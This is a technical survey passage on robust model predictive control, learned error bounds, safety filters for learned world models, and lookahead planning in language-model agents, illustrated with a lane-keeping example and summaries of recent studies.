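A planner that ignores its own future corrections has to prepare for errors that those corrections would prevent. Putting feedback into the plan is therefore useful even when the agent replans after every step and will correct its errors anyway.

With K = 0, the error in the lane follows e⁺ = 1.1e + w, the open-loop growth from earlier. The plan starts from the measured position, so the error is zero at first and the tube grows step by step. The table shows how much of the lane is left for the plan at each step.

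| Steps ahead | Largest error, no feedback | Room for the plan | Largest error, K = −0.6 | Room for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.14 | none | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Without feedback, the tightened constraint set is empty at step 8, so a planner with an eight-step horizon finds no valid plan from any position, even the exact centre of the lane. Lengthening the horizon this far leaves the planner unable to act, although the vehicle is easy to control.

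With feedback, the error levels off, so looking further ahead uses up almost no extra room. Something similar happens in the stable systems in the analysis of rollouts, except that here the designer creates the stability by choosing K. The correction reduces the stretching factor from the environment's 1.1 to 0.5.

For this protection to hold, the agent must measure the offset at every step, but it can run the slower search for a new plan less often. Raković and Mayne prove that an agent can carry out an entire plan, including the feedback corrections, and stay in the tube until it reaches the terminal set.

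### Choosing the feedback gain

A stronger correction gives a narrower tube but uses more of the available steering. The table compares several gains for the lane example, using the same gain for the tube and the terminal controller in each case.

| Gain K | Largest error | Limit on planned offset | Limit on planned steering | Terminal set | Shortest horizon that covers the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
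| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.467 | 2 |
| −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.264 | 3 |
| −1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | none |

With a gain of −0.3, a one-step plan is feasible from every starting point, but the planned path must stay in the middle half of the lane. At −1.1, the feedback cancels each error completely at the next step, and the plan has the most freedom. However, this gain works poorly as a terminal controller because it reaches the steering limit at small offsets. At −1.6, the vehicle overcorrects and swings from side to side, so the tube is as wide as at −0.6 and the corrections use most of the available steering.

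The tube can also widen along the plan. *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* (Zanon and Gros, 2021) compares the constant tube of Mayne and colleagues with the growing tube that Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa published in 2001. The growing tube starts from the measured state with no error and tightens the constraints further at each step, as in the right-hand columns of the earlier table, while the constant tube uses the full width from the beginning.

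Zanon and Gros prove that every plan the constant tube allows has a counterpart under the growing tube, but some plans the growing tube allows have no counterpart under the constant tube. In their two-variable example, the controller with the growing tube first applies the largest possible control, which the constant tube rules out, and the two systems follow different paths. In most cases, the two controllers apply the same controls. In the lane, both versions accept the same starting points at horizons of 1 and 2.

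### The price of preparing for the worst

A tube has to contain the error from the worst case, a constant push of the largest possible size. If w is instead +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the typical (root-mean-square) error under K = −0.6 is about 0.12, but the planner still allows for 0.2. At every step it reserves a fifth of the lane and 30% of the steering for a run of pushes in the same direction that may never occur.

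The guarantee also covers only the states for which someone has found an invariant set. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, measured how much this can leave out on a two-wheeled balancing robot. They calculated a set of states from which a simple feedback controller provably brings the robot upright, but the set was very small. They then simulated 5,000 random starting states with each of three controllers: the feedback controller, ordinary MPC with a 20-step horizon, and MPC with a growing tube.

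All three controllers brought the robot from the same 58.48% of starts into the proven set, where its recovery was certain. The robot could therefore recover from far more states than that small set contained, but looking 20 steps ahead didn't add any. These results hold only for the sampled states and don't guarantee recovery from the states between them. The real robot, which ran only the feedback controller, recovered from a disturbance that kept it within the estimated range and fell after one that pushed it beyond that range.

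The planner can reduce the waste by adjusting the feedback along with the path. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) does this for nonlinear systems, in which the size of an error's effect depends on the state. Its planner approximates the system by a linear one around the planned path. The approximation error grows with the square of the distance from that path, so a wider tube means a larger model error, which requires a wider tube. The planner resolves this circular dependence by choosing the path, the feedback gains and the width of the tube together.

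The proof of recursive feasibility shifts the old plan and adds a term to compensate for the change in the linear approximation. The full method worked on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a horizon of 10. Another simulation landed a rocket with 17 state variables, and each planning update took about 20 of the 50 milliseconds available. The rocket met all its constraints while flying close to them. A comparison controller used the same model but treated the constraints as "soft", meaning that it could break them but was penalized for doing so. It always found a plan, but it broke safety limits by a wide margin and oscillated.

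For the rocket, however, Leeman and colleagues left out the terminal constraints and the term for the approximation error, to avoid designing them for that system. As a result, the proof fully covers only the smaller example, but the landing is still good evidence that planning with tubes works in practice.

Computing the sets is also difficult because their shapes become complicated as the number of variables grows. Raković (2023), in *The Implicit Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control*, reformulates the constant tube so that the planner can use a standard optimization program without constructing the sets explicitly. *Once upon a time step* (2023) instead considers the effect of model errors at a single time step. Its design conditions only require that some valid action will exist at the next step.

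All of this assumes that errors have a maximum size. If wind speeds follow a bell-shaped distribution, for example, they have no upper limit, so no tube of finite width can contain every possible path. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) handles such disturbances by relaxing the constraints when an unusually large disturbance makes them impossible to meet. The planner then always has a solvable problem, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

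### Planning with a separate model for each distance

The shifted-plan argument requires that when the agent plans again, its new prediction for a given moment lies inside its old prediction for the same moment. This happens automatically if the agent makes both predictions by repeating the same one-step model, because it has learned what w was at the first step and has one fewer unknown error to allow for.

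Direct multi-step models use a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. They are attractive for robust control because a designer can bound each predictor's error directly instead of accumulating one-step bounds. But they don't guarantee that a new prediction set lies inside the earlier one for the same moment. A two-step prediction made now and a three-step prediction made one step ago come from different models with different error bounds, so both sets can contain the real state without either lying inside the other.

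Suppose the lane agent's three-step predictor gives a range of 0.6 to 0.95 for the vehicle's position, which is within the lane. One step later, its two-step predictor gives a range of 0.7 to 1.05 for the same moment. The old plan now fails the check, and the planner may find no valid plan, even though the earlier prediction still holds and rules out any position above 0.95.

*Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (Steffen and Cannon, June 2026) describes a remedy that uses this earlier prediction. At each step, the algorithm checks the shifted plan with the new predictors. Wherever a new prediction breaks a constraint, the algorithm replaces it with the older prediction for the same moment. The older predictor starts from the earlier measured state and uses the actions already taken, followed by those still planned, as inputs. The agent can therefore keep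 improving the plan instead of having to follow the old one.

The algorithm handles the end of the plan separately because the old plan didn't reach that far. If the new final prediction falls outside the terminal set, the algorithm shortens the horizon by at most one step from the old plan's. The new plan then ends at a time when the old plan had already placed the vehicle in the terminal set. When the horizon is one step, the vehicle is already in the terminal set, and the terminal controller keeps it there. The algorithm restores the full horizon as soon as the predictions allow.

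Steffen and Cannon prove that if the first problem has a solution, every later one does too, and the system always meets its constraints. They also bound its long-run average cost. Their method replans after every step, whereas earlier methods with multi-step predictors could carry out a block of actions before planning again.

They demonstrated the method on a simulated nonlinear system with two variables and a horizon of 10. To provoke the problem, they doubled the error bounds of the three-step and four-step predictors. The planner had a valid plan at the start. At each of the next two steps, it had one only because it substituted older predictions. From the third step on, it needed no more substitutions.

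This example tests the method's logic more than its value for learned models, because its multi-step predictors were a known one-step model applied repeatedly. Shortening the horizon can also make the plan less efficient, which Steffen and Cannon intend to avoid by combining predictors more freely. The method's most demanding assumption is that every predictor has a hard error bound that holds for all allowed states and plans. Someone who knows the system's equations can calculate such bounds, but a bound estimated from a finite sample of a predictor's errors is approximate, and its confidence level depends on the sample size.

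## What the guarantee is worth when the error bound is learned from data

The lane agent's tube works because its designer knows that w never exceeds 0.1. With a learned model, the agent has only a finite record of past errors, and later ones may be larger. If the real limit is 0.15, a steady push of that size moves the vehicle 0.3 from its planned path, but the tube allows only 0.2.

The main ways to get an error bound from data are set-membership methods, Gaussian-process confidence bounds and conformal prediction. Each relies on some other assumption in place of a known limit on the error. Their guarantees differ in whether they are certain or only probable, and in how many steps they cover.

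### Keeping every model that fits the data

A set-membership method starts with all models of a given form and discards those that the data rule out. Suppose the lane agent knows that x⁺ = a·x + u + w and that |w| ≤ 0.1, but doesn't know that a is 1.1. In two tests on an empty road, without steering, the vehicle goes from 1 to 1.15 and from −1 to −1.02. The first result is possible only if a is between 1.05 and 1.25, and the second only if a is between 0.92 and 1.12, so a must be between 1.05 and 1.12. If the agent plans with the middle value, 1.085, its one-step error inside the lane is at most 0.035 from the coefficient plus 0.1 from the wind. More data can reduce the error from the coefficient but not the error from the wind.

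In *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) design a controller for systems whose equations combine known functions of the state with unknown coefficients. The controller minimises an upper limit on the worst cost under any model still consistent with the data. They prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too, and that the system always meets its state constraints.

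This guarantee holds with certainty if the list of functions is complete and the limit on disturbances is correct. Wei and colleagues suggest estimating that limit from statistical analysis of the noise or from past experience, so it could be wrong. A wrong limit sometimes produces a contradiction. If the lane agent had assumed |w| ≤ 0.05, its two tests would have left ranges of 1.10 to 1.20 and 0.97 to 1.07 for the coefficient, which don't overlap. But a wrong limit can also exclude the real coefficient without producing a contradiction.

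Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients*, plan directly from one recorded trajectory of an unknown linear system, without an explicit model. They again assume a known limit on the noise. They also compute the terminal set from the noisy data and prove recursive feasibility. Their guarantee covers limits on the controls, so in the lane example it would cover the steering limit but not the edges.

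### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives a standard deviation with every prediction. It relies on a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the model's errors in two situations are related, usually according to the distance between them. With a common bell-shaped kernel, a length scale of 0.5 and one noise-free measurement of the error, the standard deviation drops to 20% of its original value at a distance of 0.1 from the measurement, but is still 99% at a distance of 1. If the designer assumes a smoother error, with a length scale of 2, the same measurement reduces the standard deviation at a distance of 1 to 47%, which makes the bound there about half as wide.

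The guarantee requires a known limit on how rough the error can be, as measured by the kernel, and noise without extreme outliers. Then, with probability 1−δ, the real error lies within a calculated number of standard deviations of the prediction for all states and actions at once, so the probability doesn't fall as the run gets longer. That number is often large, and designers who replace it with two to get a narrower tube lose the guarantee.

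Data that a controller collects while it runs need special care because the controller's reactions to past noise make later measurements depend on that noise. In *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Mazare and Ramezani (2026) derive a confidence bound for a linear predictor that accounts for this dependence and holds simultaneously at all times. They use the bound to prove that recursive feasibility holds with a probability the designer chooses.

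*A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) uses a Gaussian process less directly, to learn how strongly different combinations of disturbances and parameter changes would destabilise the system. The scheme simulates the most destabilising combinations and builds a set of prediction errors from the results. It then adds a safety margin and adjusts it according to how often the system has broken its constraints.

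On a simulated power converter with drifting parameters, the scheme met its target violation rate at a significantly lower average cost than the robust and stochastic controllers it was compared with. The target is a long-run average, so a 1% rate permits 10 violations in 1,000 steps, even if all 10 are consecutive.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require knowing the system's equations or how smooth the errors are. The designer sets aside n transitions that the model didn't train on, calculates the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

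The guarantee assumes that the next error is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the last five, so the bound fails with probability at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any model, since a poor one gets a wide bound. But a small δ requires a lot of data. For δ = 0.001, the designer needs at least 999 held-out errors, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest of them.

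The 5% is an average over situations. Suppose the lane agent spends 4% of its steps on a windy bridge, where the error is always 0.3, and the error elsewhere never exceeds 0.05. With enough data, a 95% bound will be at most 0.05, so it will be wrong at every step on the bridge even though it meets its 95% target overall.

One remedy is to let the bound vary with the state and action. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, train a neural network to estimate the size and shape of the error in each situation, then use conformal prediction to determine how much to enlarge the estimates. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do the same for a world model learned from images. The tube is then wider at the bridge if the network has learned that errors are larger there. If it hasn't, the bound can hold on average and still fail at the bridge.

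### From one step to a whole run

If a bound fails at each step with probability 0.001, and failures are independent, the chance that it holds for all 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. The chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 steps, 63.2% over 1,000, and more than 99.99% over 10,000.

Without independence, a 0.1% chance of failure per step can produce anything from a 0.1% to a 100% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps. It is 0.1% if all the failures fall in the same few runs, and 100% if every run contains exactly one. Adding up the per-step probabilities gives an upper limit that holds in every case. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer can allow a failure probability of only 0.00001 per step, and conformal prediction then needs at least 99,999 held-out transitions. Nath and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability over the T steps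 of a plan in this way.

A failed bound doesn't always cause an accident. If the lane vehicle is exactly on its planned path, a push of 0.15 leaves it inside the tube. These figures are therefore upper bounds on the risk of an accident and may greatly overstate it.

The designer can also calibrate on whole runs by taking the largest error in each held-out run and applying the same rule to these maxima. For a failure probability of 1%, 99 runs are enough. At 1,000 steps per run, that is about as much data as before, but only the runs have to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls adding up the steps' failure probabilities naive and gets tighter bounds by weighting the errors within each trajectory. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses a conformal bound over a finite horizon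 to guarantee stability and safety for that horizon.

The scope of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a new case. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates on complete planning problems, so its guarantee extends to problems with new surroundings and goals, provided they come from the same distribution. The closest earlier method covers only the execution of one given task.

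| Method | Main assumption | What it computes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set membership | Known form of model and known limit on disturbances | All models that fit the data | Certain, for the whole run |
| Gaussian process | Known limit on the roughness of the error | A prediction and a margin for each state and action | Probability 1−δ, for all steps together |
| Conformal, on single steps | Exchangeable steps | A high percentile of held-out errors | Probability 1−δ, for one step |
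| Conformal, on whole runs | Exchangeable runs | A high percentile of each run's largest error | Probability 1−δ, for one run |

### Whether a valid plan will still exist

The proof of recursive feasibility needs the error bound to hold at every step, because the shifted plan is certain to be valid only if the last error stayed within the bound. With a learned bound, the probability that a valid plan exists throughout a run is at least the probability that the bound holds throughout. That lower limit stays at 1−δ if one event covers all steps, but falls as the run continues if each step brings a new chance of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore give one probability for carrying out a single plan and a lower one for a run in which the agent plans R times.

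Updating the bound during the run can make planning impossible. Suppose the lane agent plans two steps ahead, with a gain of −0.6, and is at x = 0.95. With a bound of 0.1, every position in the lane has a valid plan. A gust then leads the agent to double the bound to 0.2. The tube now extends 0.4 to either side, the corrections can use up to 0.24 of the steering, and the terminal set shrinks to |z| ≤ 0.267. A two-step plan now exists only for offsets up to about 0.90, so the agent has no valid plan at 0.95.

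Li avoids this by making the constraints soft, so the planner can always return a plan, though not always a safe one.

### A test on a chaotic system

In *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, Razani (2026) carried out the whole process in simulation, from data to model to error bound to tube. The task was to make one four-variable chaotic system follow another. From 1,500 samples, a regression method that drops terms with small coefficients recovered all 11 nonzero coefficients to within 0.0001. The bound on the error in the predicted rate of change was 0.0018.

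The controller planned 20 steps (a tenth of a second) ahead and corrected errors at every step, so chaos had little time to magnify them. The system stayed inside its tube for all 20,000 steps, the planner always found a plan, and the controls peaked at 70% of their limit.

The result is weaker evidence about learned bounds than it seems from these numbers. The model's error accounted for less than 1.4% of the margin in the main control channel, and the rest covered an outside disturbance and the time between samples. Razani raised the sampling margin from 2 to 11 because, at 2, the system had left its tube at 5 steps in one channel and 4 in the other. The error bound was 2.7 times the largest error in the simulation that also served as the test. It matched a bound calculated from the true equations, but a designer who needs to learn a model doesn't have those equations.

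The training data also contained no noise, and the candidate terms included all the right ones. The proof did not guarantee that the controls would stay within their limit of 1,100. The worst-case calculation allowed values up to 2,680, and Razani could only check that the simulated controls never reached the limit.

### Safety filters

Before each action by a learned policy, a safety filter checks whether a backup policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over for that step.

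The rule u = −0.4x can serve as the backup because it keeps the vehicle in the lane from any starting point in the lane. The filter only has to check that the vehicle will still be in the lane after the next step. If the policy proposes u = +0.1 at x = 0.6, the vehicle reaches at most 0.86, and the filter accepts the action. At x = 0.8, the same action could take the vehicle to 1.08, so the backup steers by −0.32 instead, which brings it to 0.66 or less.

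The guarantee holds however bad the learned policy is, because it depends only on the check and the backup. If the backup has no proven invariant set this large, the filter can simulate the backup for H steps and check that the system ends in a state where it can stay, such as a standstill. The filter then relies on the model's predictions for one step of the policy and H steps of the backup.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) extended this idea to robots that rely on camera images. Its latent safety filter works on the compressed state z of a world model. A classifier trained on examples of failure gives each state a margin l(z), which is negative for failures. The filter also needs a value V(z), the smallest margin that will occur from z onward under the best possible backup:

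V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next state, and a negative V means failure can no longer be avoided. The latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so reinforcement learning estimated V and trained the backup on imagined rollouts. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch to the backup with a smooth correction of the action. In *AnySafe* (2025), while the robot is running, a user can provide an image to specify what it should avoid.

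In these filters, the state, the predictions, the definition of failure, the value and the backup are all learned. An overly optimistic world model can therefore make the filter intervene too late.

### When the latent state leaves out the danger

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested what happens when the latent state omits an obstacle. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and velocity readings. The backup action was braking. An action counted as a hazard if the ball would hit something during the action or while braking.

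A classifier gave each action a danger score, and conformal prediction set the threshold for refusing it. With δ = 0.02 and 598 held-out hazards, the threshold was the 11th lowest hazard score. A new hazard from the same distribution has at most an 11/599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below it. If the backup works from every state the filter considers recoverable, this also limits the chance that any one step makes recovery impossible.

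The researchers compared three representations for the filter: the planner's own latent state, the same kind of latent state with safety labels added to its training, and a representation from a separate network trained only on safety labels.

| Filter works from | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
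| Latent state trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target, within statistical error, but the one that used the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. On 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, it never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one, while the separate network distinguished them in 86% of pairs. The planner's encoder had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without keeping information about the block, and no classifier can recover information that the encoder has discarded.

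The omission also made the filter refuse more safe actions. Mootz and colleagues divided each latent space into cells of similar states and actions. A filter that treats each cell as a unit has to refuse every safe action in a cell that also contains a hazard. Such cells contained 96% to 97% of safe actions with the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% with the separate network.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The separate network cut these figures to 6% and 1%. These results come from one maze and one world model.

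### When the controller leaves the data behind

The calibration in the maze covers random actions like those in the recordings, not the actions a planner proposes. Conformal guarantees for controllers generally have this problem. A controller that uses a new bound acts differently and reaches different states, so its calibration data become less representative. A planner that prefers small predicted errors can also favor plans that lead to places where the error estimate is too low, just as it finds plans whose value the model overestimates.

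Srinivasan and colleagues give more weight to calibration data near the planned state and action. The guaranteed probability then falls below 1−δ by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of errors at that state and action differs from the distribution in the data. Calculating this shortfall would require knowing the errors at the planned state and action, so the formula shows what weakens the guarantee but not by how much.

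One response is to stay near the data. Nath and colleagues require the whole tube to remain inside a region that contains most of the calibration states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats a state as unsafe when an ensemble disagrees strongly about it. But a robot restricted in this way may avoid anything unfamiliar, even when it is harmless or needed to get back to safety.

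Cautious exploration lets an agent move beyond its training data gradually, by taking only actions that its current bound shows to be safe and using the results to tighten the bound before going further. Srinivasan and colleagues' planner can leave the data temporarily if it stays farther from obstacles. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, it was safer than planners with a fixed bound or no bound.

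Exploration is hardest when the most informative measurements are also the riskiest. In the set-membership version of the lane example, one measurement at offset x determines the coefficient a to within 0.1/|x|. The uncertainty is ±0.33 at an offset of 0.3 and ±0.1 at the edge of the lane, where a mistake is most likely to take the vehicle out.

### Updating the bound while the agent runs

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) points out that exchangeability is easily violated when each state depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal prediction deals with this by adjusting the bound during the run, widening it after an error above the bound and narrowing it slightly after an error below. Over a long run, the share of steps at which the bound fails approaches the target, whatever the data look like.

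Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a latent safety filter on this method. After each step, the filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new image. It uses the recent differences to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the least safe state within it. A fixed maximum radius keeps the filter from considering meaningless states.

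In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks in an ensemble all made the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement hardly changed, and the filter based on that disagreement let the car crash. Cao and Bansal's filter measured the error directly and steered away in time. In a simulated robot-arm task with altered timing or delayed images, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

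They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had either succeeded or failed. When the images were 10 steps old, their filter rescued twice as many of the failed attempts as the best competing filter. Old images look familiar, which may be why the ensemble filter responded so weakly to them. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others.

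The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits only the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that this happens at no more than 47% of the steps in a 1,000-step run. The guarantee doesn't restrict which steps these are, so they could include the ones at which the tomato is about to fall.

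Even this guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and they may not once the filter starts taking recovery actions that the calibration data lack. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The filter starts with the maximum radius as a precaution, but the radius shrinks after a stretch of accurate predictions and widens again only after the model has been wrong.

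## Language-model agents: looking ahead and working through long tasks

Tubes and error bounds mostly measure a prediction's error as a distance between states. An agent built on a language model works with web pages, files and messages, where no such distance is available. It reads a goal and a description of its situation, writes an action such as a click or a command, reads the result, and writes the next action. The model's training text describes many websites, kitchens and offices, so the model can also serve as the agent's world model by writing down what an action would probably do before the agent takes it.

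### Planning with written predictions

On a real website, an agent can't try every option and then go back, because some actions, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that predicts in words what each option would do before it acts.

At each step, WebDreamer gives the language model GPT-4o a screenshot, and the model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change, then rates that description as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings for each action, carries out the best-rated one and repeats the process on the new page. This is model predictive control (MPC) with predictions written as sentences instead of numbers. In one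 example, the agent needs a disk from an online shop and can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

WebDreamer succeeded on 37% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real websites, compared with 26% for an agent without lookahead. On VisualWebArena, which runs its own copies of websites, it raised success from 17.6% to 23.6%. A tree search that tried actions on the VisualWebArena sites themselves, resetting them to go back, reached 26.2% but took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

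These results use a planning horizon of one step. Horizons of two and three steps beat no lookahead but did worse than one step. To look two steps ahead, the model also has to choose its next action on a page that exists only as a description. It tended to choose actions that would help with the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. Every first action then seemed to lead somewhere useful, so the ratings no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

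Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to the predictions, because rating the actions without descriptions helped only a little. But removing the descriptions removes both the prediction and a piece of text about each action, so the comparison can't show whether the predictions have to be accurate.

### A placebo for predictions

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two using ALFWorld, a text-based household in which the agent does tasks such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. A conventional planning program computed the shortest solution from every state, so the researchers could grade each choice exactly. They collected 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions, one of them impossible in the current state. A language model rated each action after reading a note about it, and the researchers changed only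 the note. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the top-rated action was the best one.

| Note about each action | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Gemma, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its own predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
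| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True results added 8 to 11 points, but the models' own predictions did no better than neutral text. Swapping the notes between actions lowered scores by 5 to 8 points, which shows that the notes influenced the ratings. The predictions must therefore have lacked useful information.

The most important part of a prediction was whether the action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was already at a garbage can and could see the CD it needed. Llama predicted that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD, and this pointless move then scored higher than picking up the CD. The larger models predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, but the failures they correctly predicted were mostly for actions they had already rated lowest. Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5%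 to 72.6% with Qwen's predictions instead of its own. Much of the remaining benefit of true results came from facts no model could have worked out, such as what is in an unopened drawer.

The predictions did help over whole games. Agents based on the two larger models played 134 new games, with these success rates in percent.

| Agent | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without rating its options | 74.6 | 77.6 |
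| Rates its options without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Reads what it last saw at each destination | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Reads its own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Reads the true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Most of Qwen's predictions about where to find things were still wrong. When the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there 32% of the time, twice the 16% rate for first visits without lookahead.

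Chen and Chen argue that writing a prediction helps because it makes the agent restate what it already knows when it has to choose. Late in a game, the history is long, and an action such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't include what the agent saw there ten steps ago. Writing out the expected result repeats that observation. With predictions, Qwen revisited places less often and finished in 13.7 steps on average instead of 17.3. Using notes that only repeated earlier observations gave two thirds of the gain. The isolated decisions came from early in a game (the median was the third step), so there was little history to restate.

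The explanation fits Qwen well. Its scores correspond to 117 of 134 games with recalled observations, 119 with true results and 121 with its own predictions, which are too close to rank. The explanation fits Gemma less well, because rating its options made it perform worse, and its own predictions only brought it back to about where it had been without any rating. The study also covers just one environment, one step of lookahead and models much smaller than the current leading ones. Still, an improvement from lookahead is poor evidence that a language model predicts its environment well. Researchers have to test that by comparing its predictions with what happens.

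### An exact simulator that agents used badly

A better world model would help only if agents could use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment. Before each real action, an agent could try any action in the copy and see the result. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

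The researchers tested nine models that process both text and images: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a mini version of each, two Llama 4 models and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They didn't test Claude or Gemini, and newer models have since replaced all nine. Five of the nine used the simulator in fewer than 30% of tasks, including GPT-5 at 21%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them. (Most of the models hardly ever simulated anything when the tasks were questions about pictures, but there the simulator was a video generator and not an exact copy.)

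Access to the copy changed average success by between −8 and +2 percentage points, and six of the nine models got worse. GPT-5 gained most on the two puzzles where one bad move can make success impossible. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, but fell slightly on navigation. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

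The agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress, or simulated only the action they already favoured and took the result as confirmation. Failed attempts also contained more simulator calls, although harder problems could explain both the failures and the extra calls. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several alternatives and compare them. In WebDreamer, ordinary code runs this comparison at every step, so the language model cannot skip it. A similar fixed procedure gave the models the true results in Chen and Chen's study, and those results helped.

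### When other players also act

In a household or a puzzle, nothing changes until the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets that all take effect at once. To predict the next board, a world model must predict what the six other players will do.

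A small language model trained on recorded games predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when it received every player's orders. Accuracy fell to 21% when it received only the agent's own orders. Using a larger model, providing a longer history, or asking the model to predict the other players' orders first barely narrowed this gap.

The researchers then tested plans in which the agent controlled one country for ten phases of the game. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres, the cities that decide the game, as it started with. A fixed policy, trained to imitate human players, chose the agent's orders based on the boards the world model predicted. The researchers then replayed those orders in the real game.

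| World model | Success inside the model | Success of the same orders in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the game | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, trained on the game | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When the policy chose its orders from the real boards, it succeeded 65% of the time. The drop from about 83% to 65% occurred because games inside three of the four models went better for the agent than real games do. The further drop to about 40% also reflects blind execution. The replayed orders took no account of what the opponents really did, like the lane vehicle that drives eight steps without measuring its offset. An agent that replanned after each phase would avoid some of that loss.

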